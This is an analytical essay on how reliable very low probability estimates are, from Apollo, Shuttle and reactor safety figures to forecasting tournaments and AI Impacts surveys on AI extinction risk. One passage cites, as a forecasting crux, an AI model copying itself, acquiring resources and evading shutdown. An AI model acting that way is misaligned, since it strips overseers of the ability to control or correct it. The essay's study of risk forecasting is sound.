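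NASA then attempted seven landings and achieved six, and all the crews it sent to the Moon came home. If each attempt had had a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least six successes in seven would have been about one in ten million. With a 75% chance per attempt, it would have been 44%. Nobody knows whether General Electric's figure was for one flight or for the programme, or which design it assumed, so this record can't show for certain that the figure was wrong. After a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967, NASA rebuilt the spacecraft and its safety procedures, so the Apollo that reached the Moon may have been much safer than the one General Electric assessed.

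### What a single outcome can show

Fermi's chain reaction happened once, and the General Electric figure may also have been for a single event. We can still use one outcome to compare two forecasters by calculating the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave. We then multiply our earlier odds between the two forecasters by this ratio to get the new odds.

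If one person had given the Moon landing a 50% chance and another 5%, its success would favour the first by only 0.50/0.05, or 10 to 1. Someone who initially trusted the second person's methods 20 times as much should still favour those methods by 2 to 1. Even a forecaster who had been certain of success would gain only 20 to 1 on the person who said 5%. In general, if an event to which you gave probability p happens, it can count against you by a factor of at most 1/p.

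| Forecaster A says | Forecaster B says | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10 to 1 for A | 1.9 to 1 for B |
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 for A | 9 to 1 for B |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 to 1 for A | 1.01 to 1 for B |
| 3 in a million | 0 | B is refuted | 1.000003 to 1 for B |

If Szilard had said 90% in 1939, the success of the chain reaction would have been 9 to 1 evidence for his estimate over Fermi's 10%. That is some evidence, but a single lucky guess can produce the same odds. The first bomb test, in July 1945, gave almost no evidence about whether the chance of igniting the air was zero or three in a million. Governments have since conducted about 2,000 more nuclear tests. If each had carried an independent risk of three in a million, there would still have been a 99.4% chance that none of them ignited the air.

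A few more outcomes may not help much either. Alan Shepard, the first American in space, told the Academy of Achievement that the astronauts had thought they had about an 88% chance of mission success and a 96% chance of survival. All six astronauts who flew in the Mercury programme survived. The probability of that is 78% if each had a 96% chance of survival and 99% if each had a 99.9% chance. Six survivals are therefore less than 1.3 times as likely under the higher figure, although the risk of death is forty times lower.

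One outcome is highly informative only if somebody had called it nearly impossible. That happened with the Space Shuttle.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA had to estimate the Shuttle's chance of failure because it planned to use one to launch Galileo, a probe to Jupiter with a plutonium power supply, and the White House required a safety review of any launch of nuclear material. The main danger was the Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. As IEEE Spectrum recounts, the first contractor found that earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed between one time in 59 and one in 34. The committee supervising the work decided that those records were out of date and assumed a failure rate of one in 1,000 for each booster, with one in 10,000 as an alternative. In 1983 a second contractor used the same kind of records to estimate a rate of about one in 100, and complained that the earlier study had collected the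 data and then disregarded them.

In 1985 NASA's Johnson Space Center put the chance of a break in a booster's case or joints at one in 100,000. Its analysts had chosen a level on a scale of likelihoods, and a separate table translated that level into the word "remote" and that number. Fermi had used "remote possibility" to mean a chance of one in ten.

On 28 January 1986, during the 25th Shuttle flight, hot gas burned through a booster joint on *Challenger*, and all seven people on board died. The physicist Richard Feynman, who joined the commission of inquiry, reported in *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ran from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. He pointed out that at one in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300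 years and expect to lose only one.

Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, still told a committee of Congress that the real risk would be one in 100,000, "and that is our design objective". He said the figure came from engineering judgement. A design target had come to be used as an estimate of the risk, much as Compton's limit had.

Feynman preferred to base his estimates on counts of past failures. A safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about one in 24. Many of these were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought one in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might get it below one in 100. The main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half. He guessed that there might be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000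 seconds. Each mission used about 500 seconds, so this gave a chance of one in 500 per engine per flight. Managers had said one in 100,000 for the engines too.

Feynman also used near misses as evidence of risk. On earlier flights, gas had partly eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. Officials noted that the erosion was only a third as deep as a ring could withstand, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was evidence that nobody understood the joint. Without the erosion evidence, 24 safe flights would have proved little, because a run that long has about a 5% chance of happening even if every flight carries a 12% risk. To support a risk of one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

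The Shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011. *Columbia* broke up on its return from orbit in 2003, so NASA lost two. If the risk had been the same on every flight, the chance of exactly two losses would have been:

| Risk on each flight | Chance of exactly two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 24% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in a million |

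The record favours the engineers over the managers by more than 200,000 to 1, and *Challenger* alone favoured them by nearly 800 to 1.

But the risk wasn't the same on every flight. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate it for NASA. The risk barely fell during the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It then fell in steps after accidents exposed those causes, dropping by almost a factor of ten overall. Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, quotes a newspaper account of the results that puts the risk at one in nine for each of the first nine flights and one in ten for each of the next 16.

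If that is right, even the engineers initially underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten, and NASA had only a 7% chance of reaching its 25th flight without a loss. Analysts working in hindsight may overestimate how likely the failures were, because they know what broke. Still, the flight record doesn't rule out the recalculated risk, which implies about a 25% chance of losing no more than one Shuttle in 25 flights, as happened.

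The New York Times (2005) reports that NASA put the risk at one in 50 when shuttle flights resumed in 1988 and had lowered it to one in 254 by 1998, before new studies raised it to one in 123. The shuttle flew 110 times after *Challenger*, with one loss. The probability of exactly one loss in 110 flights is 24% if the risk is one in 50 and 28% if it is one in 254, so more than twenty years of flights did little to show which estimate was closer. A hundred flights are enough to reveal a thousandfold error in an estimate, but not a fivefold one.

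### Melted reactor cores

Engineers estimating the risk of a nuclear accident in the 1970s had plenty of records for pumps and valves, but far too few serious accidents to calculate a rate from. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen directed for the American government, therefore calculated the risk from the failure rates of individual parts. Its analysts started with a fault such as a burst pipe and traced what could follow if each safety system worked or failed. To take made-up figures, if a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that branch leads to a melted core once in 100,000 years. The analysts added up all the branches and got about one core melt in 20,000 years of operating a reactor.

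Multiplying like this assumes that the analysts have allowed for anything that could break several parts at once. Two pumps that each fail one time in 100 will both fail one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but one time in 100 if they always fail together. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but could not say whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. The group was sure that the study had greatly understated its error bounds, the range within which the true values were supposed to lie. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable. Two months later about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

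The world has accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at the study's rate we would expect about one core melt. Since 1975, five power reactors have had major core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima in 2011. If these were independent events, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. But a single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. If we count them as one accident, there have been three accidents, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. The study also covered only two American designs, and Chernobyl's was very different. American reactors alone have had one core melt in something like 5,000 reactor-years, and the chance of at least one at the study's rate is about 22%.

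So the estimate was probably too low, by a factor of perhaps three to five if we apply it to the whole world. Lewis was right about the error bounds. Still, the error was much smaller than the Shuttle managers'. The study had also found that small leaks and operator mistakes were more dangerous than people had assumed, and both contributed to Three Mile Island.

The better estimates came from people who had failure records for the parts and used them. The committee overseeing the first Shuttle study had the rocket data but set it aside. Years of operation then exposed the worst estimates and let engineers fix some of the problems. Fermi had neither failure records nor repeated trials. Anyone estimating the probability of building a Friendly AI would also lack both, because no workable design exists yet and so there are no parts with known failure rates.

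### Which numbers people remember

These cases are a biased sample of the figures people have given in advance. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book on AI by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, retells the Fermi story in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*. The story is good because the chain reaction worked. If uranium had failed as beryllium and indium did, Fermi's ten per cent would have been a reasonable guess, but few people would have heard of it.

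When successes are retold more often than failures, even well-calibrated experts can seem far too pessimistic about new technology. Suppose forecasters give 100 projects a 10% chance each and exactly ten succeed, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Later writers mention 80% of the successes but only 5% of the failures. Readers then hear about eight successes and, on average, 4.5 failures, so the projects seem to have succeeded 64% of the time. The same thing happens when people cite Google and Apple as start-ups that beat the odds and leave out the start-ups that failed.

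Selection bias makes experts look too optimistic about safety. People remember the Shuttle managers' estimate of one in 100,000 because *Challenger* exploded. Engineers have surely given equally careless numbers for machines that never failed, but nobody investigated those. A low probability usually becomes famous when the unlikely thing happens. The fear of igniting the atmosphere is an exception, which people remember because of what was at stake.

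Memory also changes the numbers. Szilard recorded his account about twenty years after the conversation, and Fermi had died in 1954. Later accounts turned Compton's limit into an estimate and attributed General Electric's calculation to NASA. Even the official Shuttle figure is uncertain. NASA's director of Shuttle operations later told the Los Angeles Times, in *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, that the estimate before *Challenger* had been one in 10,000, ten times the figure that Feynman reported from managers.

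To find out how accurate such forecasts are, someone would have to collect them before the results were known and include those about projects that failed. Hardly anyone now asks what chance of success engineers gave the nuclear-powered bomber, which the United States spent about 15 years and a billion dollars trying to build before President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961.

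## Experiments and tournaments on very small or untestable probabilities

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, run by the economist Ezra Karger, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and Josh Rosenberg, set out to collect forecasts of threats to humanity. Tetlock had earlier used contests on elections, prices and protests to find superforecasters, people whose forecasts were unusually accurate. He could identify them because the outcomes were known within a year or two. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that such contests are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes for the long-run outcomes are hard to find.

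### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters and half were specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear war and biology. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that combining specialists' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would produce estimates both groups could accept.

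Karger explains the procedure in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts privately, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. They next moved into mixed teams, and finally saw what other teams had concluded. They could revise their forecasts at every stage, and the organisers asked them to explain their reasons, which ran to about five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments had helped most, and the winners received cash prizes. The organisers could not check forecasts about 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so they rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers to those questions.

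Writing the definitions took about six months, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. The organisers asked separately about extinction and about "catastrophe", which meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The final medians for 2100 were:

| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
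| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | about 0.004% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |

The two groups agreed about asteroids and other natural dangers, for which there are millions of years of evidence, but disagreed about dangers with no such record. The specialists were therefore not simply more alarmed about everything.

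Estimates also varied widely within each group. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report that the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48. The middle half of the superforecasters' answers ran from practically zero to 1%. The two groups' medians differ by a factor of only eight, so whether someone is an AI expert is a limited guide to their estimate.

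Neither group was a random sample. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were plainly wrong and they had more enjoyable things to do. The most worried specialists may have stayed away too, because they wanted to spend their time reducing the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a bias among AI researchers in general, many of whom entered the field because they believed AI could change the world.

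### What the arguments changed

The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by more than half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio fell by only a third, from about twelve to eight. In log odds, the gap went from 11 decibels to 9. The ratio is what matters to anyone who multiplies these probabilities by the harm extinction would do.

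Even this small change may not have come from the arguments. Karger notes that it is statistically significant only if the forecasts are independent, but the participants had been talking to one another for months. News of the growing attention to AI safety at the time may also have reassured the experts.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesian reasoners. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two such reasoners who start from the same probabilities can't go on disagreeing once each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows it, and so on. But the participants did not all start from the same probabilities, and some exchanges gave them little to update on. Karger recalls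 an expert who based a forecast on Toby Ord's book about existential risk, and a superforecaster who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion.

Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when there would be no result to show whether they were wrong. They found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits people who sincerely expect AI to improve at an ordinary pace for three years and to become dangerous in thirty.

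### From 2% to one in thirty million

The institute also put the questions to 912 college graduates from the general public. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, between those of the specialists and the superforecasters. Karger first wondered whether he had learned anything by asking the other two groups.

In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of events with known probabilities. These included a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The respondents then estimated the chance of each disaster by filling in the X in "1-in-X".

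| | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

No discovery about AI between the two surveys could justify a change this large. Most of these people probably thought "possible, but very unlikely" and had no number in mind. Someone expressing that as a percentage may write 1 or 2, because everyday percentages mostly lie between 1 and 99. The same opinion becomes one in several million in the "1 in X" format, which people usually see in reports about lotteries and lightning.

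Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a similar example in an interview. She called herself an optimist about whether AI would cause human extinction. When the interviewer asked whether that meant a probability of zero, she said no, maybe 15%.

The second set of answers is not reliable evidence of what the respondents believed. Specialists and superforecasters both put extinction from natural causes alone at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. Extinction from any cause must be at least that likely, yet the public's second answer is 600 times lower than that figure. The examples seem to have lowered people's answers, much as percentages had raised them. When the institute removed the rarest examples and asked again, several people picked the lowest probability still on the list. Karger doesn't know whether they were badly calibrated or were only trying to say that the risk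 was very low.

The experiment changed both the form of the answer and the list of examples. Researchers could separate their effects by showing one group the same examples written as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%, and having another group answer as "1 in X" with only common events as examples.

Nobody yet knows whether the second format would change experts' estimates as much. The institute had not tried it on specialists or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview in 2024. Their estimates would probably change less, because many specialists had settled views before the tournament and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. But the effect on the public was so large that a much weaker effect on experts would still matter. If the new format lowered the AI experts' median by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, their 3% would become about 1 in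 33,000.

Researchers can test which format works better by asking questions with known answers in several ways and seeing which way brings people closest to the recorded rates. Karger's examples include the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, or that a falling fridge kills someone. Pavel Atanasov is leading a large experiment of this type. In early results from a few hundred people, some formats produced more accurate answers than others. In 2025 the institute still listed its work on low-probability forecasts as forthcoming. A format that makes people accurate about bee stings might also help them express a belief about extinction, but it can't provide the missing evidence for that belief.

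### Paying people to predict one another

The organisers rewarded forecasts about 2100 using a method called reciprocal scoring. In its basic form, organisers split people into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median. If the other group is working hard to find the truth, the best way to predict its median is to do the same. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, tests in some practical settings, including forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, found that the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

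They argue that the method depends on two assumptions: that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that forecasters have no easier way to guess what others will say. Both are doubtful for extinction from AI. More effort may not help if there is little evidence to find. Since the institute has published its medians, anyone in a future tournament can guess that the others will start from 3% and 0.38%. If everyone guesses this way, they will all earn high scores without thinking about AI.

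For example, a person paid to predict the public's median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI would have earned a perfect score by answering 2% in the first survey and 1 in 30 million in the second. Yet at least one of those answers is wrong by a factor of hundreds or more as an estimate of the actual risk.

Reciprocal scoring can still show whether people understand one another. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. The organisers could detect this mistake within months. It may mean that the believers spend much of their time with others who share their worries. It doesn't show that their own estimates of the risk are too high, because a person can misjudge what others think about a danger and still be right about the danger.

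### Where the two camps disagree

The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI for an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which opponents try to locate the source of their disagreement. The "concerned" participants were all specialists, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. Each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it. This time they forecast existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. The concerned group's median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The gap narrowed by about two decibels, as it had in the tournament.

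Karger rejects the idea that the two sides disagreed because they hadn't listened to each other, since by the end each could explain the other's arguments. He had hoped their forecasts for the next few years would differ, because events would then settle the disagreement. The participants therefore looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. The question that would most change the concerned group's views was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade attempts to shut it down.

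The sceptics gave this a 1% chance. If it happened, their credence in catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, their credence would fall to about 0.09%, because today's credence must equal the probability-weighted average of the credences they might hold later. They therefore expected to learn almost nothing from the question, even though they agreed a positive answer would be alarming. Karger reports that the best question anyone found would narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point on average.

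The camps agreed about much despite the gap between their headline numbers. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Participants in the 2022 tournament had also been fairly close on when advanced AI would arrive, with the specialists expecting it in 2046 and the superforecasters in 2060. They differed far more about what would follow, as AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

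The 22 participants also estimated the chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, or would at least halve the population and greatly reduce human wellbeing. The concerned group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. If the sceptics spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, far more than the 0.12% they gave to existential catastrophe by then. They must think that the danger comes mostly later, or that most of the bad outcomes would not be permanent.

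Karger attributes the remaining disagreement to long-run expectations and general views of the world, such as how fragile societies are and how well governments respond to new dangers. This may well be right. If it is, the 3% and the 0.38% partly reflect people's opinions about history and politics, so evidence about AI alone would not make the two estimates agree.

### Three years later

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the institute graded the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Overall, the superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists answering questions in their own fields. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than the general public.

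The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was no sign that even it beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule predicting no change would also beat every forecaster on human extinction in each year until extinction happened.

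On AI, both groups expected less progress than happened, and the superforecasters were further off. Three of the four outcomes below were scores on standard tests for language models, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance in a contest for school students:

| What happened | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
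| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The specialists averaged 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would give about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists. But all four depend on the same rapid improvement in language models, so someone who underestimated that improvement would probably underestimate all four results. A fair figure is closer to the ratio for a single result, perhaps 3 or 4 to 1.

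The specialists' greater faith in technology made their forecasts on green technology less accurate than the superforecasters'. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in green technology, and the specialists predicted faster progress in both fields. Their better forecasts on AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to expect rapid progress as well as special knowledge.

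The institute compared each participant's short-run accuracy score with their estimates of long-run risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. The more accurate forecasters were therefore not consistently more or less worried about the long run. Karger had expected an unclear result. Before the questions closed, he compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the least worried third and found that their short-run forecasts were much the same, so scoring those forecasts could do little to show which group was more accurate.

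The next questions close in 2030, and a few divide the groups more sharply. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists put this at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. A yes would favour the specialists by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. Even a yes would be evidence about how fast AI advances, and the camps already agreed that AI would probably become very capable this century.

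### Can a track record reveal skill at rare events?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more questions and more time would not solve the problem. Suppose one forecaster puts extinction from AI at 1% and another at one in a million. The first may have a better record because she is slightly more accurate about everyday events, but still enormously overestimate rare ones. They claim no scoring rule adequately penalises this mistake.

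In their thought experiment, a forecaster called F knows and announces the true probability of every event. G also knows the true probabilities but never gives a forecast below 1%, so he says 1% when the truth is one in a thousand. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They say it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance that F outscores G with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that systematic overestimation of rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

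These enormous figures come from the assumption that F and G forecast different events. Their scores then differ mostly by luck, because one of them gets more predictable events than the other. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of a hundred million also leaves out the constant factors in their formula. With the constants included, the number of forecasts needed is about 21.6/q⁴, where q is the lowest probability that G will announce. If q is 1%, that is about two billion forecasts.

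Tournaments usually ask everyone the same questions, so most of the luck cancels out. Suppose an event's true probability p is below the floor q. Under the logarithmic score, F gains about q − p on G if the event doesn't happen and loses ln(q/p) if it does. With q at 1% and p at 0.5%, F gains 0.005 in 199 cases out of 200 and loses 0.69 in the other, for an average gain of about 0.0015.

Averaged over all values of p between 0 and q, F's lead per event has a mean of q/4 and a variance of about q/4. After N such events, her total lead has a mean of Nq/4 and a standard deviation of √(Nq/4). On the usual bell-curve approximation, she has a 95% chance of being ahead when the mean is 1.645 standard deviations, so

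√(Nq/4) = 1.645, which gives N = 10.8/q.

If the events have probabilities of all sizes, only a share q of them fall below the floor, and F and G give identical answers to the rest. The number needed is then 10.8/q².

| What F and G forecast | Floor of 1% | Floor of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Different events of all probabilities | 2 billion | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| The same events of all probabilities | 108,000 | 11 trillion |
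| The same events, all with probabilities below the floor | 1,080 | 11 million |

The bell curve fits only roughly here, because only about five of the 1,080 rare events will happen. A more exact calculation raises the figures in the last two rows by about 30%. The Brier score works just as well when both people forecast the same events, and it requires about 800 rare events for a floor of 1%.

So a refusal to go below 1% is quite detectable. Detecting it would take more than the 38 questions the institute has graded, but a large forecasting website could gather 1,400 questions about unlikely events in a few years. Larger errors take fewer questions to detect. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million, probably none of them will happen, and that result is about 20 times as likely under a forecast of one in a million as under a forecast of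 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for very small probabilities. Showing that a forecaster is wrong never to go below one in a million would take at least 11 million independent questions about events even rarer than that. Scott Alexander's million predictions would fill 27 long books, and 11 million would fill nearly 300. Ordinary track records don't help either. Karger says that most research on forecasting uses questions where the right answer lies between 20% and 80%. In a three-year tournament on world politics, thousands of forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points. That is excellent for a forecast of 60%, but 3 points is about eight times the superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI.

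Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that scoring pushes forecasters towards high numbers, which is only partly right. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0 for something that then happens, so they think a forecaster with a wide range of estimates will rationally choose one near the top. But as they concede in a footnote, the score rewards people for announcing the mean of their range. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should announce about 0.5%. That is near the top of the range, but it is also the correct credence for a single event, by the same averaging rule that applies to future credences, and it misleads only readers who take it for the middle of the range.

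Their objection about reference classes holds regardless of this arithmetic. They imagine a forecaster with a superb record on elections who predicts that aliens will land within a year, and say that the record would not persuade them. A record of forecasts on 1,400 unlikely events would show that a person can tell 1% from 0.1% for events like those. The events would probably include lost satellites, freak weather and surprise resignations, few of which depend on whether people can control a machine more capable than they are.

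The outcome will also do little to show which group forecast better. The specialists gave humanity a 97% chance of not being wiped out by AI by 2100, and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%. If humanity does survive, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1.

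## Surveys of experts and models built step by step

A forecasting tournament on extinction takes months and involves a few hundred people at most. A survey can reach thousands, and a single author can build a model by dividing the path to catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities. If these methods independently produced similar numbers, that would be some reason to trust the result.

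### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field four times since 2016. The results of the fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, although the researchers had answered in December 2024. They gave the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median had been 5% in each earlier round:

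| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median for extinction or similar | Even chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

(The 2016 survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes, asked a slightly different question, about a long-run outcome that was "extremely bad", such as extinction.)

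The median doubled, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, so many say 5% or 10% and few say anything in between, which means a small shift in answers can double the median. Across three wordings of the question in the latest survey, 51% of researchers answered 10% or more. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have dropped below 10%, most likely to 5%.

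AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2016 and from six conferences and journals for its latest survey, so some of the change in answers between rounds may reflect who was invited.

Nine in ten of the researchers invited to the latest survey did not reply. The true share who would answer 10% or more could therefore be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the non-respondents would have, to about 95%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't rule them out. In 2023 AI Impacts compared groups of researchers and found that most had responded at similar rates. This makes some biases less likely, but it can't show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply than unworried colleagues in the same group.

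Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less in the places AI Impacts drew its list from. Some have given figures elsewhere. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of these companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The organisation behind the interviews admits that it found people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

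The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. In December 2024, 34% of the researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI developed more slowly, and another 34% preferred a faster pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may well have changed between the surveys, but they asked different questions, so their results don't measure any change exactly.

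### The effect of the wording

In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three direct questions about extinction. One of them, new that year, asked about extinction within 100 years.

| Cause of "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
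| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

Extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the researchers whose question mentioned loss of control gave higher figures. The groups were large and random, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the medians in 2022 showed the same pattern. Mentioning loss of control suggests a specific story, which probably made extinction seem more believable.

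The forecasts of dates have a similar problem. In the latest survey, researchers expected an even chance by 2042 of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked them when machines could take over every occupation, they answered 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is 56 years.

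Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* described the 2023 survey result as a 5% chance that AI would become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity. But the 5% also covered disempowerment without extinction, and the median answer to the question about control was 10%.

### What a median of guesses measures

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted, so at least half the respondents are at or above it. The mean also depends on how extreme the other answers are. Ten invented answers reproduce both of the latest figures: 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 10, 20, 40 and 85%. Their median is 10% and their mean is 18.3%. If the highest answer fell from 85% to 50%, the mean would fall to 14.8% and the median would stay at 10%.

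The real answers are about as scattered as these. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 2023 answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points and that the middle 90% of them ran from 0% to 70%. With 1,321 answers, the standard error of the mean is 23/√1321, or about 0.6 points. Another 1,321 similar researchers would therefore probably give a mean within a point or two of 16.2%.

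This precision applies to the average opinion, which could be far from the truth. Suppose each researcher's answer contains an individual error and one that all of them share, perhaps because they learned about the subject from the same few books. Averaging many answers removes the individual errors but not the shared one. The survey's organisers warned in 2023 that such predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

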